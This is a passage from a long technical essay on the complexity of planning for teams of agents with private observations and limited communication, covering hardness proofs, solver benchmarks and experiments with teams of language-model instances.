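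Gray's two generals lack this advantage because the sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived. Instances that write to one reliable log that they can all read are closer to the model of Sudhakara and colleagues than instances that send each other separate messages.

Sometimes the agents' actions affect whether they can communicate. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models this by giving each agent a random waiting time, with probabilities that can depend on the state and the actions. When its waiting time is zero, an agent posts its history to a shared "blackboard" and acts on everything posted there. Otherwise it acts on its own memory. The model includes free communication, silence, fixed delays and costly messages as special cases.

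Al-Husseini and colleagues compute the best achievable reward with no channel, with one that works only some of the time, and with one that always works:

| Task | Steps | No channel | Some of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a tiger behind one of two doors | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Fighting fires | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Pushing boxes | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
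| Evacuating patients by air and sea | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In the evacuation task, an unreliable channel gives 96% of the value of a perfect one, while in the fire-fighting task even perfect communication adds very little. How much effort a team should put into communication therefore depends heavily on the task.

The general problem is NEXP-complete, since it includes the Dec-POMDP. Al-Husseini and colleagues also prove their model equivalent to the pooled problem, which is only PSPACE-complete, in the sense that both can express the same situations. This equivalence doesn't make planning easier. Their translation includes whole histories of actions and observations in each observation, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so the pooled version may be far too large to solve.

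### Sharing and informative observations together

Since even full sharing leaves a PSPACE-hard problem, faster planning needs some further assumption about what the agents observe. Xiangyu Liu and Kaiqing Zhang, in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, assume that the team's joint observations always carry a minimum amount of information about the state. For any two beliefs *b* and *b*′ about the state, they require

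‖*O*ᵀ*b* − *O*ᵀ*b*′‖₁ ≥ *γ*‖*b* − *b*′‖₁,

where *O*ᵀ*b* gives the probability of each joint observation under the belief *b*, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ must therefore predict noticeably different observations. For example, a sensor that reports the true state with probability *γ* and a random state otherwise meets the condition exactly. If *γ* were zero, its reports would be useless.

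Neither this condition nor sharing is enough without the other. Sharing alone can leave the team with a POMDP whose observations carry almost no information about the state. Informative observations alone don't help if the wrong agent has them. Suppose one agent sees the full state but can't act or send messages, and its partner must choose every action from poor observations. Their joint observations reveal the state, but the partner still faces an arbitrary POMDP. Liu and Zhang prove that planning is PSPACE-hard in both cases.

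When a team has both, the planner can discard most of the past, using a method that Golowich and colleagues developed for a single agent in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022). Each new joint observation corrects errors in the belief, so old observations soon stop mattering and the planner needs to remember only a recent stretch of the common information. The length of this stretch grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. The number of possible stretches, and hence the running time, is then quasi-polynomial, or roughly *n* to the power log *n*. For *n* = 1,000, the square is a million, *n* to the power log₂ *n* is about 10^30, and 2^*n* is about 10^301. Quasi-polynomial algorithms are therefore a large theoretical improvement over exponential ones but can still be far too slow to use. In Liu and Zhang's bound for learning, the exponent also contains 1/*γ*⁴,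 so when observations are half as informative, the exponent is at least 16 times as large.

Most of Liu and Zhang's results concern equilibria, not the best plan for the team. An equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing alone. It can fall short of the best plan, as it did when both rescuers followed their signals despite the penalty of 20. The best plan is always an equilibrium, so it is at least as hard to find:

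| What the team has | Nearly an equilibrium | Nearly the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing, but uninformative observations | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Informative joint observations, but no sharing | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Both, for several standard sharing patterns | Quasi-polynomial time | Quasi-polynomial time under further conditions |

Finding an exactly optimal plan for the agents in the second row is NEXP-complete, because this problem includes the Dec-MDPs of Bernstein and colleagues.

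The best plan needs further conditions because the coordinator has to choose all the prescriptions together at each step. With two possible observations there are only sixteen pairs to try, but if an instance may see any of 1,000 log entries, it has 2^1,000 prescriptions even with just two actions. Liu and Zhang prove that this choice is NP-hard for two agents. They give three conditions under which it becomes manageable:

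- **Turns.** Only one agent at a time can affect the state, the others don't share their actions, and the reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each agent's action.
- **Nested information.** The agents can be put in an order in which each one knows all the private information of those before it.
- **Separate parts.** The state, observations and rewards split into independent parts, one for each agent.

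For a team that shares everything with a one-step delay, their theorem for the best plan requires the state, observations and rewards to separate in this way. The shop doesn't meet that condition, because restoring the database can undo another instance's work on the payments. If the shop's joint logs are informative enough, the three instances can find a near-equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that their plan will be close to the best.

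### Choosing what to share

When messages are penalized, a team has to plan its communication as well as its actions. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) split each step into two stages, one for choosing what to share and one for choosing what to do, so a task of *H* steps becomes one of 2*H* steps. The agents already share some information automatically, and the penalty applies only to what they share beyond that.

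Planning is easier if the automatic sharing is "quasi-classical", meaning that whenever one agent's action affects what another knows, the second agent also knows everything the first one knew when it acted. Liu and colleagues prove that without this property, the problem is PSPACE-hard even if the joint observations are informative. If the penalties for sending messages are high, the agents may not share the missing information themselves.

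Liu and colleagues show that finding the best plan is also NP-hard if an agent can decide whether to share based on something only it has seen. They therefore require the decision to depend only on common information, although the message may contain private information. The database instance could follow the rule "report after every restart that everyone knows about", but not "report only if the database is corrupted". The second rule needs less communication and lets the other instances learn from silence, but that kind of signalling is part of what makes planning difficult.

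Under these and some further technical restrictions, Liu and colleagues obtain an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal plan in quasi-polynomial time, provided that choosing the prescriptions at each step is manageable. They also tested a learning version on two small benchmarks, with automatic sharing after one step. On a ten-step version of the tiger task, the average score rose from 3.31 with no extra sharing to 3.87 with free and full sharing.

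On the other benchmark, Grid3x3, full sharing did best over four steps, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.14 for no extra sharing. But over ten steps it scored only 0.15, while no extra sharing scored 0.73 and sharing with the smallest penalty scored 1.03 after the penalty was subtracted. Extra information without a penalty can't lower the best achievable score, so the learning method must have failed to find a good policy. One likely reason is that full sharing gives each agent many more histories to learn from and respond to.

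### The number of bits is a separate limit

The free-communication theorems assume that a message can hold everything its sender has just observed. If messages must be shorter, a team can fail even when the computation is trivial. Set disjointness is a standard example from communication complexity, the study of how many bits separated parties must exchange to solve a problem.

Suppose a shop has *n* orders. One instance has the list of refunded orders, another has the list of shipped orders, and they have to find out whether any order is on both lists. A single instance with both lists could check this almost at once. Two instances that must always get the right answer need to exchange at least *n* bits in the worst case, however fast they compute.

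The proof uses the cases in which the second list contains exactly the orders missing from the first. There are 2^*n* such cases, one for each possible first list, and the correct answer is always "no overlap". If two of these cases, with first lists *X* and *X*′, led to the same conversation, swapping their second lists would also lead to that conversation, because each message depends only on the sender's own list and the earlier messages. The instances would then answer "no overlap" in both swapped cases. But *X* and *X*′ differ in at least one order, and that order is on both lists in one of the swapped cases, so the answer there would be wrong. The 2^*n* cases therefore need 2^*n* different conversations, which takes at least *n* bits.

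Allowing a small chance of error reduces the communication needed if the lists are short. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a method by Johan Håstad and Avi Wigderson that needs only *k* bits, up to a constant factor, for two lists of *k* orders each. It can use shared random numbers, which copies of a model can get from a common seed. The numbers define a long sequence of random sets of orders. The first instance names the earliest set that contains its whole list, which takes about *k* bits. The second instance then crosses off every order on its own list that isn't in that set, which removes about half of the orders the lists don't share. The instances take turns until one list is empty or it is clear that some orders will never disappear. For lists of 1,000 orders out of a billion, this takes a few thousand bits, while sending one list in full takes more than 20,000. No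 method can improve on *k* bits by more than a constant factor, unless the lists contain close to half of all the orders or more.

The number of bits a team needs to exchange can be a poor guide to how long planning takes. In the tiling problem, the two agents could exchange 80 bits instead of searching for a trillion-cell tiling. In the disjointness problem, the instances have no difficult computation to do, but a million orders can require a million bits. A network can carry those 125 kilobytes in a fraction of a second, but a model that receives them as text has to read 125,000 characters.

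The amount each instance must read also limits how many instances can share everything. If each of 1,000 instances reports 1,000 words per step, every instance must read almost a million words before it acts. Its context window may hold only a few such steps, and an instance that drops part of the shared record no longer has the common history that the pooled plan depends on.

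## Whether the hardness reaches good-enough plans

The hardness of team planning extends to some good-enough plans but not all. No fast algorithm can estimate the best achievable score to within a fixed margin on every input. But the tiling problems used to prove that exact planning is hard all have a plan that is easy to write down and almost never fails.

In those problems, two agents each see one random cell of an *n*-by-*n* board and name a tile for it, and the team loses a point if the answers break the puzzle's rules. Suppose both agents always name *t*₀, the tile that belongs in the upper-left corner. Their answers match whenever they see the same cell, and they are right about the corner. They can lose only if the first cell is directly to the left of the second or directly above it. Each of these happens for *n*(*n* − 1) of the *n*⁴ possible pairs, so the chance of losing a point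 is at most

2*n*(*n* − 1)/*n*⁴ ≈ 2/*n*².

For a board of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, that is about 0.0000019. On the trillion-cell board, the team would lose a point about once in 550 billion runs. No joint policy can average more than zero, so even the best one would score almost no higher than this trivial plan. The plan does equally well in the journal version of the proof, as long as both agents repeat their digits correctly.

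Making the agents play several rounds hardly changes this. On the trillion-cell board, it would take about 550 billion rounds before the trivial plan would be expected to fail even once, and the theorem covers only horizons shorter than the number of states. A proof that good-enough plans are hard to find needs inputs on which every plan is either very good or very bad.

### Inputs with a wide gap

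Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, obtain bounds that survive approximation by treating a team as the provers in a multi-prover interactive protocol. In such a protocol, a fast computer called the verifier wants to know whether some claim is true. It puts random questions to two provers, who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk to each other during the questioning. A protocol works if it has two properties, where *n* is the length of the claim:

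- If the claim is true, some pair of strategies convinces the verifier with probability above 1 − 2^−*n*.
- If the claim is false, every pair of strategies convinces the verifier with probability below 2^−*n*.

Complexity theorists proved around 1990 that the problems that have two-prover protocols are exactly those in NEXP. The provers resemble a team with private observations. Each question is an observation, each answer is an action, and the team scores 1 if it convinces the verifier and 0 otherwise. The best joint policy is then worth almost 1 or almost 0, and telling these two cases apart is as hard as any problem in NEXP.

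The wide gap comes from how the provers must present their solution. A tiling with one forbidden pair is correct nearly everywhere, so a random check will probably miss the fault. The protocol therefore requires values of a polynomial that encodes the solution. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so if the verifier can ask about a million points, a wrong polynomial differs from the right one at no fewer than 99.99% of them. The verifier also checks the provers against each other by asking the first a chain of questions and the second for a single value from that chain. The second prover doesn't know what the first was asked, so it has to answer from a fixed table, as the agents in the tiling problem do.

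This translation is direct if a short program describes the environment. A Dec-POMDP lists all its states, and a verifier's memory may have exponentially many configurations, so the general result takes more work. Goldman, one of the three people who proved it, reports it with Zilberstein for Dec-MDPs, in which the agents jointly see the full state.

### What the result rules out

*A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, 2024) notes that for any fixed margin, such as 10%, no polynomial-time algorithm can always supply both a joint policy and an upper bound on the best achievable score, with the policy's score within that margin of the bound. Such an algorithm would distinguish the inputs worth almost 1 from those worth almost 0, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out in polynomial time.

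An algorithm might instead return a near-optimal plan without any bound. If the plan were a program that runs quickly, simulating it many times would show whether it scores close to 1 or close to 0. Such an algorithm would therefore make it possible to solve every problem in NEXP quickly using random numbers. Few researchers think this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

Neither statement rules out an algorithm that finds near-optimal plans for most inputs, plans that no agent can improve alone, or plans that beat what the team was doing before. None of these goals requires knowing how far the plan is from optimal.

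Limiting how deeply the agents model one another is an approximation that doesn't help in the worst case. Seuken and Zilberstein discuss a model in which each agent holds beliefs about its partner's beliefs, and so on to a fixed depth. The limit makes the calculation finite, but an agent may mispredict a partner that reasons one level deeper. Solving even this limited model can take doubly exponential time.

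### Teams that affect one another less

Some teams escape the worst case because of how their members' work fits together. Goldman and Zilberstein use the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own position but can't see the other, and its wheels sometimes slip. The robots have independent transitions, which means that one robot's next position depends only on its own position and action:

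Pr(*s*₁′ | *s*₁, *s*₂, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*₂′) = Pr(*s*₁′ | *s*₁, *a*₁).

The robots also have independent observations, because what one sees doesn't depend on where the other is or what it does. The only link between them is the reward they share for meeting.

In this case, a robot learns nothing about its partner from its own earlier positions, so it can forget them. Its policy is then a table with one entry for each position and time step, instead of one for every route it might have taken. For a ten-by-ten grid and twenty steps, that is 2,000 entries. A computer can check a guessed pair of these tables in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

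Small changes to the task remove this advantage. If the robots can push the same obstacle from opposite sides, each one's movement depends on the other's action. If each carries a flashlight that affects what the other can see, their observations are no longer independent.

Planning becomes easier still when the robots have a definite goal. Goldman and Zilberstein give polynomial-time algorithms for some goal-directed tasks with independent transitions and observations. If there is one fixed meeting point, for example, a planner can work out the two robots' quickest routes separately. Planning is harder when there are several possible meeting points and the robots can exchange messages along the way. A robot that has often slipped may do better to suggest a nearer point, so the plan has to specify when such a message is worth sending and how it changes the goal.

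The third way to make planning easier is to keep the number of interactions small. Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, study teams with dependencies, which are links where an event in one agent's work changes what another agent's action achieves. In the shop, releasing the payments might work properly only after the database instance has finished restoring the backup. If the number of dependencies grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, the problem is in NP. Their proof uses an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the number of dependencies, and an exponential of a logarithm is a polynomial. The base-2 logarithm of a thousand states is about ten, and ten yes-or-no dependencies have 1,024 combinations, compared with 2^1,000 for a thousand dependencies.

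If the number of dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states, the problem is NEXP-complete again, even though each agent fully sees its own part of the world and earns a separate reward. Allen and Zilberstein prove this by adapting the tiling problem so that each agent's answer affects the other's later situation.

The same hardness appears in a case that looks even simpler. Two people act independently, except that they share one rowboat for crossing a stream. If one of them takes it across, the other no longer has that option. Each can affect which actions are available to the other, but not the other's rewards or the results of the other's actions. Many problems of this kind are easy, but the class as a whole is NEXP-complete. Before this result, researchers knew only that it was NP-hard.

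The results for teams that jointly see the full state are:

| How the agents affect one another | Example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Robots with separate errands | P-complete |
| Only through a shared reward | Robots trying to meet | NP-complete |
| Through a few events | One repair that must precede another | In NP |
| Through many events | A long project full of such links | NEXP-complete |
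| Through the actions available | The shared rowboat | NEXP-complete |
| Through one another's states and observations, with separate rewards | Instances graded only on their own service, whose restarts disrupt the others | NEXP-complete |

When a job is divided among copies of a model, giving each copy its own performance target makes the rewards independent, but it doesn't make planning any easier in the worst case if the copies' actions still interfere with each other (last row).

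### What solvers reach

Exact solvers for Dec-POMDPs search a tree of partly finished policies. For each one, they compute an optimistic estimate of what it could still achieve, usually by assuming that the agents will share some of their observations. If the estimate is below the score of a complete policy already found, the solver can discard the whole branch.

The older method fills in all the agents' actions for one time step at once. For two agents with three actions and two observations, this gives 9 possibilities at the first step, 81 at the second, 6,561 at the third and about 43 million at the fourth. Koops's solver fills in one action for one agent and one history at a time, so each choice has only three branches, but the tree is much deeper. The solver also merges histories when it can prove that treating them alike loses nothing.

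Koops tested this on standard benchmarks with two agents, using one desktop processor, 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of half an hour. These are some of the longest plans that the method solved exactly:

| Task | States | Steps | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 100 | 5 | 6 |
| Mars rovers | 256 | 9 | 122 |
| Avoiding a tiger behind one of two doors | 2 | 12 | 659 |
| Emptying recycling bins | 4 | 1,500 | 112 |
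| Booking hotel rooms | 16 | 2,000 | 56 |

Koops's solver reached only twelve steps on the tiger task, even though that task has the fewest states. It got much further on the recycling and hotel tasks because their agents are linked only by a shared reward, like the robots trying to meet. The solver could merge each agent's histories into at most two groups per step in the recycling task and four in the hotel task.

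Approximate solvers reach longer horizons on the harder tasks. Koops used one algorithm to find policies that remember only the last few observations, and another to compute upper bounds on the best possible score. Over 100 steps of the box-pushing task, the policy scored 2,433.51, and no policy can score more than 2,437.45, so it achieves at least 99.8% of the best value. Random actions score −120.5. For the Mars rovers, the best known policy comes from an earlier solver and achieves at least 94% of the best value over 100 steps. For the tiger task, Koops could guarantee only 83%, though the policy may be closer to the best than that.

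Finding a good plan can be quicker than proving that it is the best. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024), the fastest run on the 2,000-step hotel task took 4 seconds to find a policy with a value of 10,002.2. This matches the optimal value, which Koops's exact method took 56 seconds to establish.

Occasional communication can make exact planning faster or slower. Al-Husseini and colleagues extended Koops's method to teams whose channel works only some of the time. The ten-step tiger task took 271 seconds with no channel and less than a second with an occasional or permanent one. But in one version of the six-step Mars task, planning took 4 seconds with no channel, 3 seconds with a permanent one and 143 seconds with an occasional one. Without a channel, their solver ran out of memory on the five-step box-pushing task, which Koops solved in 6 seconds using a tighter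 estimate. Running times therefore depend heavily on the solver's settings as well as on the task.

Larger problems become manageable when every action has a fixed result and what has happened fully determines each observation. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) makes this assumption and introduces benchmarks that scale to millions of states and thousands of observations per agent. No agent in Koops's benchmarks has more than nine possible observations at a step. An instance that reads a page of logs has vastly more possible observations, so none of these general solvers could handle the shop's repair problem in its current form.

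### Why training finds usable policies

The solver for deterministic problems builds on Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies, which improves each agent's policy in turn while holding the others fixed. It stops at a local optimum, where no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy.

The two rescuers, who lose 20 points if they enter different doors, show how much can depend on the starting point. Suppose the first rescuer starts with one of the four possible rules, the second chooses the best reply, and they continue in turn:

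| First rescuer's starting rule | Where the search stops | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | Both always go left | 0 |
| Always right | Both always go right | 0 |
| Follow the signal | Both follow their signals | −0.4 |
| Do the opposite | Both do the opposite | −12.4 |

In the last case, both rescuers usually enter the empty door, but either would do even worse by changing alone. A planner who tries five random starting rules and keeps the best result still has a 97% chance of finding a joint policy worth 0, the highest possible score.

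For larger problems, *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) aims to find a locally optimal joint policy in polynomial time. Its agents act on a limited internal state instead of their whole history. This is consistent with the hardness theorems because a locally optimal policy can score far below the best one.

Training a neural network is a looser version of the same search. It adjusts the weights a little at a time in whatever direction seems to raise the team's score, and stops when progress slows or the allotted computing time runs out. This takes much less computation than solving the planning problem, for three reasons.

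A joint policy's average score is easy to estimate by running the policy. If every run scores between 0 and 1, the average over ten thousand runs is almost always within about 0.01 of the true average, however many histories the policy covers. Training only requires finding out whether one version does better than another, so it can use these estimates instead of exact evaluation, which has to add up all the histories.

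A network also uses the same fixed set of weights for every history instead of storing a separate entry for each, so a change to the weights that helps after one timeout will often help after a similar one. The fixed number of weights rules out most of the possible policies, perhaps including the best, but sharing them across histories lets the network respond sensibly to log entries that weren't in its training data.

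Finally, developers usually train on tasks that reward partial success. Three instances that restore the website but not the payment system score higher than three that restore nothing, and training can use that difference to reinforce the better behaviour.

Training makes no progress without differences in score between the policies it tries. On the trillion-cell tiling problem, a team that always names *t*₀ could train for a billion runs and probably never lose a point, so training would not push it toward a consistent tiling. This is harmless because always naming *t*₀ is almost optimal. In the two-prover problems, nearly every policy the team tries also gets almost the same score, but that score may be 0 even when a perfect strategy exists. Training would then probably end with a bad plan and no sign that a better one was available.

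### Worst cases and very capable planners

People disagree about what these theorems imply for AI systems that plan much better than today's. Allen and Zilberstein conclude that optimal solutions to many common team problems must remain infeasible to compute. One argument extends this to capable AI and concludes that extra intelligence should help little. For example, a planner that tries every joint policy for two agents, each with two actions and two observations, must check 2^30 policies for four steps and 2^62 for five. A computer that can barely manage four steps would have to be about four billion times faster to manage five.

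Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) replies that arguments of this kind need many premises and fail if even one is false. For such an argument to hold, the problems that matter would have to be as hard as the worst case, approximate and randomized answers would have to be useless, and the AI system could not replace a hard problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. Differences in speed and resources between AI systems and people would also have to be unimportant. Small differences in the quality of decisions would have to be unimportant too, although they can add up over many decisions or decide a competition.

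Koops's results support the first of these objections. On the tiger task, an established exact solver reached six steps and Koops's solver reached twelve, on the same computer with the same memory limit. The twelve-step task has about 10^3,847 times as many joint policies as the six-step one. Better estimates of which policies to ignore made up for that factor, which no increase in hardware could have done. A more capable planner might find more shortcuts of this kind, though the theorem guarantees that no set of shortcuts will work on every input.

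The approximation result is the best answer to Branwen's point about approximate solutions, since it shows that for some problems even near-optimal plans are hard to find. It doesn't show that such problems are common in business, war or politics. Allen and Zilberstein warn that a hard worst case doesn't imply a hard average case. They call the average case a vital open problem and point out that researchers often can't define an average planning problem.

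An opponent can make hard cases more common. Cryptography works because people deliberately generate problems that are hard to solve, and an investigator who questions two suspects in separate rooms creates something like the two-prover problem. Copies doing ordinary repairs may rarely meet such cases, but they may meet them often if an adversary can separate and cross-examine them.

The theorems also apply equally to human teams, and they compare a planner with the best possible plan rather than with other planners. The hardness results alone therefore don't rule out that a group of AI instances could plan much better than any group of people, even if its plans were far from optimal.

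*AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, 2022) does compare AI systems with people. It argues that extra information-processing ability brings diminishing returns as the time horizon grows, because distant events are so hard to predict. People who use AI tools for short-term tasks could then compete with an AI system that pursues long-term goals of its own. This argument depends more on the world being unpredictable than on computation being hard, so Branwen's objections to complexity arguments answer only part of it. The point about small advantages still applies, since a slight edge in each short-term decision can become a large one over several years.

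Unpredictability also does less damage to a planner that can revise its plans. If each step goes as expected 95% of the time, a fixed plan of fifty steps has about an 8% chance of going exactly as written. A single agent can check the result of each step and replan. A team can do this together only if its members share enough of what they observe. Otherwise, one instance may change its plan in response to a log entry that the others never receive, while the others keep acting on the old plan.

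## How teams of model instances perform

The theorems about free communication assume that every instance receives every observation instantly and without error. In practice, instances can send text messages, write to shared files, report to a coordinating instance or pass on parts of their internal state. All these channels take time and fill the receiving instance's context, and that instance may still use the right information badly.

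Instances usually communicate in text. The sender generates a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the receiver has to process all of it before responding. Shared files let an instance read only what it needs, but it has to identify the relevant file. A coordinating instance can choose what information each instance gets, but the whole team then depends on those choices.

### Passing on internal states

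When a language model reads a text, it stores sets of numbers called keys and values for every token and uses them to produce later tokens. An instance can send this store, the key-value cache, to another instance instead of describing the contents in words, which spares the receiver from processing the text again. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that a cache fits directly into the receiver if both models have the same architecture. Copies also have identical weights, so the numbers represent the same thing in both. This gives copies a communication channel that people lack.

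The main gain over text is speed. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, found reports of delays 2 to 24 times shorter than with text, although the tests used different hardware and measured delay differently. The advantage grows with context length. Most methods require the sender and receiver to be the same model. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), instances of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each held part of the evidence for a question. The team needed an estimated 2.4 seconds with caches and 3.0 seconds with text. Its answers were also more accurate with caches, but it had to transfer 279 megabytes on average.

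*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) transfers less data by sending a compressed summary of what the receiver doesn't already have. In early experiments, this was 8.5 times faster than text and improved the rate of exactly correct answers by 23%. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) transfers caches even between models of different sizes, without extra training. The receiver started its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text, and mixing in the other model's cache raised its accuracy by up to 8.6 percentage points.

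Better answers don't prove that a cache conveyed anything useful. To check whether it did, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) gave receivers the cache from an unrelated example. In one test, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while swapping in the unrelated example's cache made no detectable difference. The receiver in that test needed some cache to work properly, but it wasn't getting information from it about the sender's input.

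### A hundred instances reading one another

Suppose 100 instances each write 1,000 tokens per step and read everything the others write. Each instance reads 99,000 tokens per step, so the team reads 9.9 million tokens to take in 100,000 tokens of new text. A team of 200 would read almost 40 million. After ten steps, each of the 100 instances has nearly a million tokens of other instances' reports in its context. Sending caches instead of text shortens the processing, but caches joined end to end take up as much of the context as the text would.

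A coordinator reduces this load. If one of the 100 instances reads the other 99 reports and sends back a summary of 1,000 tokens, the team reads 198,000 tokens in all, a fiftieth of the earlier total. But the coordinator still has to read 99,000 tokens, and its summary is only about 1% as long. Splitting the team into ten groups spreads the reading. Each group's lead reads nine reports and then the other nine leads' summaries, for a total of 18,000 tokens, and passes on what its own group needs. However, a detail now reaches another group only if both leads include it in their summaries, and it arrives later.

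A summary is more likely to omit important details when its writer lacks information about what the reader needs. The shop's database instance might leave out a short timeout that looks harmless, even though the payment instance can't explain a stuck order without it. The database instance hasn't observed the payment queue, so it can't identify the timeout as important.

Numerical summaries have the same weakness, but their error is easier to bound. In *MACRO-LLM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents pass on the average and variance of their neighbours' states instead of the raw data. Under some smoothness assumptions, the resulting error in an agent's expected reward is at most proportional to the variance. If nine servers are at 10% load and one is at 100%, the average load is 19%, which looks healthy. The standard deviation of 27 percentage points shows that the average is misleading,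 but not which server is overloaded.

Fixed-format messages can greatly reduce communication with little loss if the designers know in advance which facts matter. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenCoord* with two Minecraft agents, one of which knew what to deliver while the other knew who had to craft it. Each message listed the sender's next steps and the steps it wanted its partner to take. Small trained models succeeded as often with these messages as with free-form ones, while traffic fell by 92.8% and the median time to settle on a plan fell by 68.2%. The format might not suit tasks where the relevant facts are hard to predict, such as a repair with an unforeseen fault.

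Agents can also save tokens by sending fewer messages. In *From Assumptions to Actions*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026) have an agent list its assumptions about what it can't see, then score each possible message as it would a physical action. The score is the estimated probability that the assumptions hold, times the expected progress, minus a penalty for taking the action. On two benchmarks of household and transport tasks, these agents did better than agents that relied on frequent dialogue.

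### Agreeing in a network

A team may fail because it lacks information, uses its information badly or has a poor division of work. Only the lack of information matches the source of hardness in the theorems, where the agents make no mistakes with what they know.

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSNET*, tested networks of agents that all ran the same model. The agents exchanged messages in rounds, only with their immediate neighbours, and then each gave a final answer. A run counted as a success only if all the answers fitted together. There were five tasks:

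- **Leader.** Exactly one agent must declare itself leader.
- **Agreement.** All the agents must choose the same value, 0 or 1.
- **Colouring.** Each agent must choose a colour from a limited set so that no two neighbours match.
- **Pairing.** Agents must pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours are left.
- **Coverage.** The agents must choose a set of coordinators that touches every link in the network and contains no unnecessary members.

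The table gives the share of runs that five of the ten models solved in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents:

| Model | Leader | Agreement | Colouring | Pairing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 99% | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | 58% | 55% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 39% | 55% | 50% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 92% | 22% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 69% | 14% | 18% | 8% |

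Most of these models could elect a leader because their agents had different names. A name works as a role label, so the agents could choose whoever came first in the alphabet. Colouring was harder, which fits the finding by Ballestero and colleagues that copies of a model match one another more easily than they differ, though colouring also takes more negotiation.

Success fell as the networks grew. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was nearly zero on every task with 100 agents. Part of this drop occurs because a run fails if even one agent answers wrong. If each agent were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all 16 agents in a network would be right in 61% of runs, but all 100 agents in a larger one would be right in only 5%.

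The failures in the large networks occurred even though the agents had enough rounds to share all the information they needed. If *D* is the largest number of links separating any two agents, the agents had 2*D* + 1 rounds. One agent could have collected a map of the whole network in *D* rounds, found a solution and sent it to everyone in another *D*. In the transcripts that Grötschla and colleagues studied, some agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, some followed a strategy they had never mentioned to their neighbours, and others accepted false claims about the network without question. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

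### The same budget for one agent and for a team

A team uses more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same budget. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four team designs on six benchmarks. In one design, the agents worked independently and the system combined their results at the end. In the other three, the agents reported to a coordinator, talked to one another, or did both.

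The table gives the single agent's average success rate, then the relative change with the worst and best team designs:

| Task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

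Using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all tasks and designs. The financial tasks divide well because different agents can read news, company filings and operating data at the same time, and a coordinator can combine what they find. The crafting tasks divide poorly. A single agent can make a wall in three short steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which was a poor division of the work because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

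Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to.

The budgets were only roughly equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which enforces a strict per-task token limit in its own tests, notes that Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, while teams with a coordinator took 27.7. If the teams did get more computation, their losses are even more striking, but the extra computation may explain some of their gains.

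In tests on application development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that total token use kept rising as teams grew. The number of tokens used per agent fell until teams had about eight members, then rose again.

### Pairs of coding agents

Software is a good test of coordination because two changes that each work alone can fail when combined. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from real open-source projects. In each task, two agents running the same model are each assigned one feature to add to the same code. They work in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. The test then merges their changes and checks both features. For comparison, one agent adds both features.

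Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% for two agents to 46.5% for three and 30.0% for four. These models date from 2025, and the paper has no results for their successors.

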